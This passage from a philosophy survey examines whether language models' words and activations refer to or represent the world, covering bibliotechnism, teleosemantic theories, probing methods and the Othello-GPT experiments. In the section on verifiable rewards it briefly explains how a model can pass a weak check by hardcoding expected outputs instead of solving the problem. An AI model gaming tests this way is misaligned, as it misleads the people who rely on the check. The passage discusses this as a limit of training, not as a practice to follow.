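Jessica Pepp drops the requirement of an intention in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025). Millière and Buckner call her account "austere" because it allows that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a name's reference. She draws on cases in which people refer to something involuntarily, and on children's competence with language. If she is right, a model's lack of intentions doesn't prevent it from borrowing a name. Her account still has to explain why "Napoleon" doesn't refer to the emperor when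 Kripke uses it for his aardvark. One natural answer is that deciding to use a name differently breaks the chain, even though continuing the chain requires no decision.

### Models as libraries

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explore a similar idea, which they call bibliotechnism. It develops the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses. On this view, models transmit what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has basic meaning because an agent produced it. A printed copy of the word has derivative meaning, which comes from its causal connection to what the biographer wrote.

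Language models also produce sentences that nobody has written before, so bibliotechnism has to explain how a new sentence could have derivative meaning. Lederman and Mahowald argue that inheriting the meaning of each word is not enough. Suppose a program copies single words at random from a corpus and happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The word "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare, but they judge the sequence meaningless because it is a fluke. Now suppose a program takes that sentence from a book and replaces "Shakespeare" with "Plato". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program has preserved the structure of a meaningful sentence.

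Lederman and Mahowald think that language models preserve a more general property, which they call intelligibility. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. They take this as evidence that whether the output is intelligible depends causally on whether the training data is, and they say that this dependence can make the inherited words form a meaningful sentence. They admit that this comparison is a rough test.

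### Names that a model makes up

New names are a harder problem for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, to pick a historical person, give them an unrelated made-up name, and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This seems to be Robespierre. But if nobody in the training data had called Robespierre "Marion Starlight", the name can't have inherited its reference from the data.

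In their other example, a model makes a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it, and uses the names to describe it. Here even the things named would be new. Lederman and Mahowald expect that models could do this, but do not report a test.

They consider four ways in which people might supply the missing reference:

- Human feedback during post-training might connect the model's words to the world. Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that models without such feedback could do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
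- The developers might have intended whatever the model produces to have meaning, much as a thermometer's maker intends every reading to indicate a temperature. But suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot, while another builds the same model to measure the probability of sentences. It would be odd if only the chatbot's new names referred.
- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But a randomly generated prompt could happen to contain the same request, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
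- The reader's understanding might give the name its meaning. They find this the most promising option, but it may let in too much. If frogs evolved to make a croak that sounds like "rain" only on nights before rain, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, though the croak wouldn't be an English word.

Lederman and Mahowald answer that the model may have intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, it did if attributing that intention to it explains its behaviour well. They claim only that new names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and they have some sympathy for keeping bibliotechnism and denying that the made-up names refer. A reader could work out that the text describes Robespierre even if the name had no referent, so this denial is less strange than it sounds.

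According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp suggests that a model may need only a more basic capacity to have a particular thing in mind, which would not require full beliefs or intentions. If so, borrowed names could refer when the model mechanically repeats them, but new names could refer only if the model could already have a particular thing in mind. An argument that the model has this capacity therefore can't assume that its new names refer.

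### Ants, photocopiers and activations

A theory of reference shouldn't count every word-shaped pattern as referring to something. In 1981 Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and the track doesn't depict him. Mandelkern and Linzen adapt the story so that ants form what looks like an English sentence about Peano. The causal-historical theory correctly implies that the ants' pattern doesn't refer to Peano, because the pattern, unlike a model's output, has no connection to anyone's use of the name.

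Lederman and Mahowald describe a page from a biography of Shakespeare that flies into a malfunctioning photocopier, which copies it by accident. The words on the copies still refer to Shakespeare, and the theory should allow this, since an accidental copy can be as wrong about him as the original. But nobody would conclude that the photocopier has internal states about Shakespeare. If a machine can produce words that refer without representing anything, the fact that a model's words refer is not evidence that the model represents anything.

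Emma Borg holds a similar view, according to Millière and Buckner. She thinks a model's outputs have the standard meanings of their words because the model's use of language defers to the linguistic community. But she thinks the model still lacks "original intentionality", the capacity to produce meaning that doesn't derive from anyone else's, which she believes agency and conscious understanding require.

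The theory also applies less naturally to activations than to words. People use the name "Feynman" with one another, and a model's output can continue that practice, but no community uses an activation to talk about him. When a model outputs his name, the word may refer to him even if the activation behind it tracks only which tokens tend to follow "Richard". The training text connects that activation causally to Feynman, but whether it is about him depends on what information it carries and how the model uses it.

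## Information, structure and training history

Philosophers developed most theories of content based on information and use to explain the minds of animals, and their standard example is a frog.

### The frog and the pellet

When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, cells in its visual system fire and the frog snaps out its tongue. Most small dark things moving around a pond are flies, so the firing carries information about flies, in the sense that a fly is more likely to be present when the cells fire. But a frog will also snap at a lead pellet tossed past it, and it seems natural to call this a mistake.

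Correlation can't explain why firing in response to a pellet is a mistake. As with Fodor's dogs and horses, the firing correlates more closely with small dark moving things in general, including pellets, than with flies. Counting only what happens in normal conditions would require a reason to call a pond with flies normal and a laboratory with pellets abnormal, and the correlations don't provide one.

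The usual solution comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived and reproduced. According to the selected-effects theory of function, a trait's function is the past effect that explains why the trait persists. A heart therefore malfunctions if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps well and makes little noise. Teleosemantics applies this idea to representation. The neural firing helped the frog's ancestors survive because it guided their tongues to flies, so its function is to carry information about flies. Firing in response to a pellet is an error because it fails to perform that function.

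A state can have such a function even if it is usually wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of an animal that has to detect predators. One missed predator may be fatal, while a false alarm wastes only a little effort, so the animal may do best with a detector that gives many false alarms. The detector still represents predators, although it correlates with them only loosely.

Teleosemantic theories differ over what the frog represents. Ruth Millikan starts from what the rest of the frog does with the firing. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it brought in food, so she takes the content to be roughly "frog food". Karen Neander starts from what the visual cells evolved to respond to, which is something small, dark and moving. On her view, a frog can see a pellet correctly and still get no food. Fred Dretske gave learning a central role. On his account, a state represents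 a condition if the state came to control some behaviour, through learning, because it indicated that condition. Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from natural selection, from learning by feedback, or from a behaviour's contribution to an individual's own survival. As Williams explains Shea's view of the frog, the snapping persisted because it caught flies or food, and it did not matter that they were black.

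On Dretske's and Shea's theories, internal states can get their functions from learning, even in a system that didn't evolve. Training changes a neural network's weights in response to feedback, so it might give activations functions much as learning does in animals.

### Two conditions for a language model

In the version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from these theories. An internal state is about something in the world if:

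1. it stands in an appropriate causal and informational relation to that thing, and
2. a history of selection has given it the function of carrying this information.

Smoke carries information about fire, but no process of selection produced smoke because it indicates fire, so smoke meets only the condition about information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models meet the same condition indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. Even the form of text carries some information about the world. The order of the verbs in "Veni, vidi, vici" matches the order of the events, and writers tend to put words for closely related things close together. Most people's links to enriched uranium are also indirect. They have never been near any, but they can think about it because they learned about it from others. Unlike a person, a text-only model has only indirect links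 to the world.

These indirect links are loose, as Williams objected, but the predator detector example suggests that a loose correlation may be enough if the state has the right function. So the selection condition matters more, and it is also harder for a language model to meet.

A language model's immediate function is to predict tokens, which is a task about language. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can also have ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting tokens, just as a heart pumps blood by contracting. If one of these is to describe the world accurately, some of the model's internal states may have the function of carrying information about the world.

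### What fine-tuning selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns models that have been through post-training. They imagine a model that already follows instructions, and judges who compare pairs of its answers purely for factual accuracy. Developers then train the model on the judges' choices. One common method, direct preference optimisation, uses the following loss for a preferred response w and a rejected response l:

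loss = −ln σ(β[ln(p(w)/p₀(w)) − ln(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives to a response, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training began, β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). At the start, p equals p₀, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves the probability of the rejected one, the loss with β = 1 falls to 0.22.

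The training strengthens internal states that help the model produce accurate answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. They can have this function even if the model is unreliable. When the model makes up a fact, a state with that function has failed to perform it, just as the frog's visual state fails when a pellet triggers it.

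But the formula contains no term for truth. Truth affects the training only by influencing which response the judges prefer, and judges make mistakes. The training might therefore select states for tracking what the judges believe, which is Fodor's disjunction problem again. A similar problem arises for an animal that learns where to find fruit, because its brain may respond to a sweet taste, which saccharin also produces. We can still say that the animal has learned where to find food, because the response to sweetness evolved as a way of detecting food. In the same way, if developers use judges because the judges can detect accurate answers, accuracy helps explain why the feedback exists. This defence is weaker when judges go by whether an answer sounds right instead of looking things up, because the training then selects for plausibility rather than accuracy.

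Grindrod (2024) objects that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure". Base models are already impressive, and he finds it odd that a bit of extra training should determine whether a model has content. He prefers to apply theories of linguistic content, including Millikan's account of how words get their functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since many simple organisms have states with content. They claim only that fine-tuning introduces a standard of correctness that depends on the world.

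Training on prediction may already have produced most of the states that a chatbot uses to answer questions, and fine-tuning may leave many of them almost unchanged, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning gives them a new function. Biologists face the same issue with traits that evolved for one purpose and persist for another. They can say that selection maintains a trait if it would have removed worse variants. By this standard, fine-tuning gives an existing state a new function only if it would have weakened the state if the state hadn't helped produce accurate answers. A state that fine-tuning never affected would keep whatever function prediction had given it.

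### What prediction alone selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about base models. Their argument starts from the fact that descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe. Thousands of differently worded reports could describe one football match that ended 2–1. A model could memorise the wordings, or it could keep track of the score and use it to predict what each report will contain. Tracking the score takes far less capacity, so training should favour it.

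They support this with a result about compression. Software can use a model's probabilities to compress a text file, storing a token to which the model gave probability p in about −log₂ p bits. This length is the training loss on that token, measured in bits, so a model that predicts better also compresses better. They add that when the data come from a structured part of the world, the most efficient compression breaks the problem down by the causes that produced the data.

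The mathematics of prediction doesn't fully support the last step, because coins and factory machines can produce exactly the same stream. Efficient compression may lead a model to track something that works like a score, but that doesn't settle what the thing is. In any case, Coelho Mollo and Millière think prediction gives a model's internal states functions that involve the world only in some domains, most plausibly in games, where fixed rules determine what can come next and sequences are much more orderly than ordinary text.

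Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. If the examples pair places with their coordinates, the correct next answer depends on geography. One theory is that the model carries out a kind of optimisation as it reads the prompt, and they suggest that this optimisation selects activations because they track the world. This stretches the idea of a selection history, though. The examples contain right answers, but the model gets no feedback on its own answer, so whether that answer is right has no effect on which states persist.

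Butlin objects to the claim that prediction can supply worldly functions. He holds that the parts of a system get their functions from what the whole system is for. A program designed to diagnose illness from a typed conversation needs information about its user's symptoms, so it may well represent rashes and headaches. A base model's function is to continue text, which seems to require only information about text. If a model correctly names Richard I as the king of England before John, it might represent that John succeeded Richard, or only that sentences saying so are common. Butlin prefers the second explanation, partly because we can also expect a base model to repeat popular misconceptions. He does not think that people give the model a new function by using it to answer trivia questions, because this use did not shape its internal states.

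But a part of a system can serve the system's purpose by tracking something different from that purpose. Natural selection favoured frogs that reproduced, and their visual cells helped them reproduce by detecting flies. Similarly, a base model's states might help it predict text by tracking facts about kings. Butlin's argument therefore depends on whether a model can get all the information it needs by tracking text alone.

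### Correspondence and how to get one cheaply

Some theories base content on structural correspondence instead of correlation. The best-known example is place cells in a rat's brain. Each tends to fire when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to fire together. The pattern of connections among the cells therefore mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings, as a map does. According to several models of route planning that Williams describes, the rat can find a short route to its goal by going through this pattern while standing still.

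More exactly, let f be a rule that pairs each internal state with an external thing. It is a structural correspondence between an internal relation R and an external relation S if, for any two states a and b,

R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

For the rat, R might be "tends to fire together with" and S might be "is next to". The two relations can be completely different, so positions in a network's activation space could correspond to dates, family relationships or colours.

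In 1928 Max Newman pointed out that such correspondences are too easy to find, in reply to Bertrand Russell's suggestion that perception gives us knowledge only of the physical world's structure. Suppose there is some relation R among four activations, and we pair them one-to-one, in any way, with four coins in a drawer. We can then define S as the relation that holds between two coins exactly when R holds between their partners, and S will mirror R perfectly. So when we learn that some relation among the coins mirrors R, we learn only that there are enough coins.

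Researchers can avoid this extreme case by choosing the relation and the pairing in advance. If they pair the activation for "Warsaw" with Warsaw, and so on for three other cities, and then ask whether the activations lie in the same order as the cities do from north to south, only one of the 24 possible orders will match. A match across many cities is very unlikely to be luck. But a large network has many directions in which to look for a match. Gröger and colleagues (2026), cited by Landau and Keren, proved that the number of possible accidental matches grows as models get larger. When they corrected for this, many similarities that others had reported between different models disappeared, although some more local ones remained.

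A non-accidental correspondence between a model's activations and the world may still explain nothing about how the model works. Words for similar colours occur in similar contexts, so activations that mirrored only the use of colour words would also partly mirror the colours themselves. Williams concludes that a correspondence can give states content only if the system exploits it, and he proposes two tests for exploitation, based on Shea's work.

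One test of whether an internal relation represents something is whether later processing is sensitive to it. If neurons differed slightly in hue, and the differences happened to mirror something in the surroundings, they still wouldn't represent it, because no process in the brain responds to the hue of neurons. Language models may pass this test for some relations. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that when certain models named a country's capital, some layers added a particular vector to the activation. The researchers took the vector from a question about Poland and added it while the model was processing other countries. This often made "Beijing" more likely for China, or "Mogadishu" for Somalia, but in 37% of cases it had no effect. Williams regards the result as only suggestive, because it is unclear whether the models compare positions in the way a theory based on correspondence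 requires.

The other test is whether the system's success depends on how well the internal structure matches the external one. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between some asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's processing might even be sensitive to the distances between its activity patterns. But the frog would catch as many flies if the asteroids moved, so the match with the asteroids does not explain its success.

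### When "Warsaw" is correct and false

To apply the test of success, we have to know what counts as success for a language model. Williams illustrates the problem by supposing that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For a while the news reaches few people, so nearly everyone still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". No one retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw" too.

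| Task | "Warsaw" before the move | "Warsaw" after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what people will write | Success | Success |
| Name the capital of Poland | Success | Failure |

Suppose 95% of new texts continue the sentence with "Warsaw" and 5% with "Kraków". A model that gives the two names these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.20 nats. If a better-informed model gave "Kraków" 95% and "Warsaw" 5%, its expected loss would be 2.85 nats. Further training on these texts would raise the probability that the better-informed model gives to the false answer, "Warsaw".

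Williams follows Shea in using a model's history to determine which task it is performing. During the original training, "Warsaw" was both the usual answer and the true one, so the record of right and wrong outputs doesn't show whether the task was to produce probable text or true answers. Williams therefore asks which property of the outputs caused the training to reinforce them. In next-token prediction, it was their agreement with the text. The training would have reinforced the most likely continuation of a sentence even if it had been false. In fine-tuning with human feedback, judges rejected some answers because they were false. Williams concludes that a base model has the task of producing probable text, while a model trained on suitable feedback can also have the task of producing true answers. After the capital moves to Kraków, the fine-tuned model's answer "Warsaw" is therefore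 a failure, even if the judges haven't heard about the move and would approve of the answer, provided that earlier judges generally approved of true answers because they were true.

### Tracking the truth in order to predict

A model's overall task doesn't determine what its parts represent, and Williams allows that a base model might track the world in order to predict text. He imagines a text by someone who knows little geography. To continue it, a model might start from the actual capitals and then adjust its answer to fit the writer's ignorance. Or it might rely directly on which city names tend to follow which country names, and either mechanism could produce the same answer, such as "Warsaw".

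Tracking the truth can sometimes help a model predict text. Suppose several people in a town each report the day's temperature, and each thermometer has its own small random error. The errors largely cancel out when the reports are averaged, so the best prediction of the next report is close to the actual temperature. A model that estimated the actual temperature would therefore predict well.

Now suppose that all the thermometers read two degrees too high. If the temperature is 10 degrees, the reports will cluster around 12, and a model that predicts 12 will have a lower loss than one that predicts 10. Prediction rewards tracking the truth only to the extent that the truth affects what people write. Here all the reports share an error, as almost all of them do in the Kraków case.

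A model might still gain from representing the truth separately from the common error. Suppose the error varies from day to day, and the texts also mention ice on the pond, snow and what people wore. These all depend on the actual temperature, so a model that estimates it can use each clue to predict the others. Likewise, if Poland moved its capital, writers would soon mention new addresses for ministries and embassies, even if some still called Warsaw the capital. The more ways a fact influences text, the more useful it is to track the fact itself, so Butlin's objection is strongest for isolated facts that text reveals only through one stock phrase.

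If a base model had an internal state with the function of tracking Poland's capital, the state would be false after the move, although the model's prediction would still be correct. Experiments are needed to find out whether any model has such a state. Williams suggests changing a model's activations to fit either the world or the statistics of words more closely, and seeing which change improves its predictions more.

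### Checked answers and tools

In 2025 and 2026, developers were also training leading models with what they call verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The program might compare the model's numerical answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run tests on code the model wrote.

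Rewarding a model for passing an automatic check removes one weakness of the argument from fine-tuning, because a false answer can't earn a reward by impressing a judge. If an internal state helps a model work out what its code will do, training preserves that state because the code then behaves as the model expected. On a theory like Shea's, this seems a good way for the state to get the function of tracking how programs behave. But the disjunction problem remains, because training selects for passing the check, which is the same as solving the problem only if the check is thorough. If the tests try a sorting program on only three lists, a program with the three correct outputs written into it will pass. Most checks also cover narrow subjects. A program that marks answers about capitals needs an answer key, and if the key is out of date, training will reward the outdated answer "Warsaw".

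Tools extend what training can select for. A coding agent that opens a file, changes it and runs it gets results that depend on the file's actual contents. If an internal state misrepresents those contents, the agent's next change may fail, and training can correct the state. The results still reach the model as text, but they come from the file itself, whereas a sentence in the training corpus may be decades old and repeated from someone else.

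Access to a tool makes this difference only if training uses the results. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model divided a spoken request into steps for a robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so in their view the robot's body added nothing to the content of the model's states. They say the same about adding a camera to a language model whose weights stay fixed. Later systems, such as RT-2 and Google's Gemini Robotics, differ because developers trained them to choose movements that achieve a goal, so physical success helped shape their internal states.

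Agents also make it less clear which system has the content. In a Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it belongs to the base model, to a planning component, or to the whole loop of model, memory and tools. They suggest different components may acquire content through different histories. For example, when an agent writes itself a note that the tests fail, the note may have content because of how the agent uses it, even if the base model had no state with that content before reading the note.

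### Swampman and his files

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks as the person would, but he has no evolutionary or personal history. If content depends on history, his internal states are about nothing, and when he says he is going home, he has no thought of a home. Many people find this hard to believe and conclude that content can't depend on history.

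Coelho Mollo and Millière construct a version for language models. A developer sets a new model's weights at random, and by coincidence they exactly match those of a fully trained chatbot. The two models give the same outputs to every prompt, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say that only the trained one has states with content because, they argue, nothing makes some of the accidental model's outputs successes and others failures. They also accept that if training on prediction alone happened to produce exactly a chatbot's weights, the model would lack whatever content the chatbot gets from fine-tuning. An ordinary copy of a chatbot is different because its weights result from the original training.

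Shea's reply to Davidson makes the conclusion easier to accept in the case of a person. Swampman has no settled content at first, but he soon starts learning from his successes and failures, which gives his states functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that brief further training would do the same for the accidental model. But if its owners never trained it again, it could answer questions for years without acquiring any content in this way.

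*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to define functions by use instead of history. An AI system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. An internal component has the function of doing whatever it contributes to that purpose, even if nobody knows how the component works. For example, Roman concrete resists seawater because of tiny plate-like crystals that no Roman could have known about. The crystals still arguably have a function, because they help the concrete do what its makers wanted. Similarly, an activation could have the function of carrying information about Poland if it helps a chatbot answer users' questions about Poland.

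One argument for this view is that researchers who study a model's internal states usually want to know why it succeeds or fails at its present tasks, and two identical files succeed or fail for the same reasons. The view implies that the accidental model would acquire content as soon as someone used it to answer questions. It also implies that a base model could acquire content this way, which contradicts Butlin's claim that a new use doesn't change what a model's states are for. A drawback is that content then depends on people's purposes. If one company used a model to answer questions and another used the same model to compress files, the same activation could be about Warsaw for the first company and about the word "Warsaw" for the second. Users wouldn't have to interpret the activation, but its content would still be less independent of people than the intrinsic meaning that Harnad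 asked for.

### Borrowed contact with the world

Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining states that evolved to help animals without language feed and escape. He thinks it loses its explanatory force when philosophers apply it to systems selected for producing adequate language. A fly affects a frog directly, whereas a fact affects a language model's training only because human raters know about it. In his view, the model is connected to the world only through the raters. He thinks organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them.

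Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that people's thoughts about uranium also depend on other people's contact with it, yet we don't call those thoughts merely borrowed. They distinguish how a state comes to be about something from whether it is about that thing. A model may depend on people to link its states to the world without needing anyone to interpret those states once the link exists. Cojocariu can reply that people who learn about uranium from a book already have many other thoughts from their own senses, while a text-only model has nothing comparable. This reply is close to Harnad's requirement that some words be directly grounded. Teleosemantics doesn't imply that requirement, because its conditions apply to each state separately. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether teleosemantics, which philosophers tested on examples such as frogs, is complete.

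Verifiable rewards reduce the role of raters, but they don't give a model anything like hunger. Cojocariu also concludes that no test in language can distinguish grounding from a sufficiently strong command of language. If he is right, researchers would have to examine a model's internal states and training instead, but neither would satisfy him if grounding requires experience.

A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post objects instead that their conditions are too easy to meet. Engineers tune the controllers that keep ovens and engines at a set level, and they keep the settings that work. The internal states of such a controller guide successful behaviour, so it seems they should have content too. A defender of teleosemantics can accept that these states have very simple content, such as that the oven is too cool, because having content doesn't imply having a mind. But then it is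 less remarkable that a language model has some content, and more important to know what that content is.

### Does the theory assume what it should explain?

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that the main theories of content can't explain how a physical system first comes to represent anything. Wu grants that natural selection is a purely physical process. But teleosemantics applies only to states that the rest of the organism already uses in the right way, and Wu thinks this means using them as representations. The theory would then explain what a representation is about while taking for granted that the system represents. If we ask how the system became able to represent, any answer in the same terms assumes an earlier ability of the same kind, which also needs explaining.

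A defender of teleosemantics can describe the first stage without mentioning content. Suppose a mutation in some ancient animal connected a light-sensitive cell to a muscle, so that the animal moved whenever a shadow passed. The shadows often came from predators, and the connection spread among the animal's descendants because those that had it escaped more often. At first the cell only caused a movement. After many generations its activity had the function of indicating predators, and according to teleosemantics, having that function was all there was to representing them.

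Wu replies to such arguments that a physical description doesn't explain why the states count as representations. To a teleosemanticist, that is like accepting that water is H₂O and then asking why H₂O counts as water. The reply is stronger if representation requires more than a selected function, as it does on Wu's notion, which requires the system's own organisation to register errors as failures. A frog that swallows a pellet may never register that anything went wrong. So Wu's argument works better against teleosemantic accounts of sophisticated thought than against teleosemantic accounts of states like the frog's.

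Wu says that language models may have compressed the statistics of text without coming to represent anything, but doesn't claim to prove it. Wu's evidence is mostly that models failed altered tasks in studies from 2023 and 2024. These failures show at most that some of the models' internal states were poor guides to the world, not that the states had no content, since a state must have content to be wrong.

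### Contents without human names

Under all these theories, a language model could represent things for which people have no word. For example, "fly", "frog food" and "small dark moving thing" are attempts to put the frog's state into English, but the frog may not divide up the world in any of these ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may be partly or wholly "alien", because the pressures that shaped its states were so unlike those that shaped ours. Training on text written by people doesn't rule this out, since a category can help predict what people write even if they don't use it themselves.

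A state that researchers label "capital city" might instead track the city that writers most often use to stand for a country. Both categories pick out Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan. They may differ for Australia, where the capital is Canberra but writers mention Sydney more often, and for Nigeria, where the capital is Abuja but the best-known city is Lagos. If the model's state picks out Sydney, it is wrong about Australia's capital but may be right about the city writers use to stand for Australia. A probe can hide this difference because researchers train it to find the closest match to their own labels. To identify what the state represents, they need cases where the candidate categories differ, which are easiest to construct in a small artificial world whose every fact they know.

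## Experiments with models trained on small artificial worlds

Researchers know every fact about an artificial world such as a board game. They can generate as many sequences from it as they like and train a new network only on those. They still need a way to tell whether an activation represents part of that world or merely correlates with it.

### Information, use and error

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns three common philosophical requirements for representation into experiments. A model's activations must carry information about a property of the input, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

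A model that gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us" may be representing the subject as singular.

A probe tests for information, in this case by telling singular from plural subjects in sentences that it did not see in training. Let H(Z) be the uncertainty about the property Z before anyone sees the activation h, and H(Z|h) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that the activations carry is

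I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

The probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z|h), so the activations carry at least H(Z) minus that loss in information about Z. If half of the subjects are singular, H(Z) is 0.69 nats. A probe with an average loss of 0.10 nats would then show that the activations carry at least 0.59 nats about whether the subject is singular or plural.

Researchers use interventions to test whether a model uses the information that probes find. They alter the activation so that probes can no longer detect whether the subject is singular, and they try to leave everything else it encodes unchanged. Suppose a model gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% before the intervention. If it was using the information about number, it should now give them roughly 50% each. A switch to 99% "was" would also make the prediction worse, but it would suggest that the intervention had disturbed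 information about tense. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues in which erasing information about number impaired subject–verb agreement.

Researchers can test for misrepresentation by correcting an activation and checking whether the output improves. This test works for a word's part of speech as well as for number. Harding imagines that the language model BERT has wrongly labeled "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, perhaps because an activation represents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could change that activation until probes classify the word as a noun, then check whether BERT becomes more likely to label the sentence grammatical.

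*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets requirements for information and use similar to Harding's, but rejects her requirement for misrepresentation. Harding includes it because she thinks misrepresentation should explain a system's failures, as representation explains its successes. The paper replies that neither explains anything alone, so we don't need the possibility of error to recognise a representation. It also objects that Harding's account is relative to a task. Harding lets the researcher choose the task that determines which outputs count as better, in order to avoid the grounding problem. Her tests can show that a state works as a representation in predicting text or in answering questions, but they can't show which is the model's own task.

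### Why a probe can mislead

Activations can pass the probe test very easily. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a network's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. For example, the words "The man with the children" determine that the subject is singular. A powerful enough probe could therefore compute the answer from any activation that preserves the words, even if the network had never computed it.

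One control is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Since that network has learned nothing, whatever the probe finds comes from the input and the probe's own training. Researchers can also use a linear probe, which only adds up weighted numbers and so can compute little itself. *Probes and Validity*, a set of notes on the method, describes another control, proposed by Hewitt and Liang, in which a probe must learn a task that the activations don't encode, such as matching words to arbitrary labels. If the probe does equally well on this task, its success on the real one is weak evidence that the activations encode the answer.

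*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends that researchers use the best probe they can find rather than a simple one, which makes sense if they want to measure all the information present. Harding wants to know what information the rest of the network can use, so she prefers probes that decode it in a way the later layers plausibly could.

Interventions can mislead too, because one activation encodes many properties. Trying to remove information about grammatical number might also disrupt the model's encoding of which words depend on which, and that disruption could cause the error in the verb. Harding suggests training probes for the other properties to check that their outputs stay the same after the intervention, and comparing the intervention's effects with those of random changes of the same size.

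### Othello-GPT

In 2021 Toshniwal and colleagues showed that a language model trained on lists of chess moves learns to predict legal moves, but they did not investigate how it encoded the board. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) investigated this for Othello, which has simpler rules. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 tiles. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

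Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a tile where a player can place a disc, such as C5; the other four tiles are full at the start. Nothing in the input indicated that C5 is next to D5, that the tiles form a square, or that discs have colours. The network had eight layers and 512 numbers per activation, and it started with random weights. The researchers trained one version on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

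The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs, which are not in the input. At the start, black has discs on D4 and E5, and white has discs on D5 and E4. If black opens with C5, this traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White can then reply at C4, C6 or E6. The only token so far is "C5", but the list of legal replies depends on the new colour of D5.

On games it hadn't seen, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5 from the random training set, which cut a quarter of all possible games. A model trained on the rest had an error rate of 0.02%.

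They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate that each type of probe reached at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The two-layer probe may have worked out part of the board itself, since it can do some computation and a short program can work out the board from the moves. But the same type of probe did far worse on the network with random weights, so training must have made the board much easier to extract. These results don't show that the model used the board to make its predictions.

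### Changing the board inside the model

To test whether the model uses the board encoded in its activations, Li and colleagues changed the encoded colour of one tile and kept the list of moves in the input the same. For example, suppose we change the encoded colour of D5 from black back to white in the opening described above. On the altered board, white could play B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5, but no longer C6. If the model's predictions change to match, they must depend on the encoded board.

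The researchers used the probe to find the right change. They calculated how to adjust the activation x so that the probe would report the altered board, then took several small steps in that direction:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's loss measured against the altered board, and α sets the step size. This works like training, except that it changes the activation instead of the weights. Li and colleagues repeated the change at several successive layers, because later layers partly restored the original colour using information from earlier moves.

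They tried this on 1,000 boards that legal play could produce and 1,000 that it could not. The altered board in the example is one of the impossible ones, since C5 is not a legal opening unless it traps a disc. If an altered board had five legal moves, for example, the researchers compared them with the model's five most probable predictions. They counted each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. Intervening reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for the possible boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 for the impossible ones.

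The impossible boards are especially informative because they never occurred in training, so the model can't have learned which moves usually follow them. This is the kind of experiment that Titus had asked for, and a description in terms of tiles and colours predicted its effects almost perfectly. She could still say that the encoded board is a statistic calculated from the moves, like the belief states in the coin example. But this statistic is the state of the game, and the model applies the rules of Othello to it even when it doesn't match the moves.

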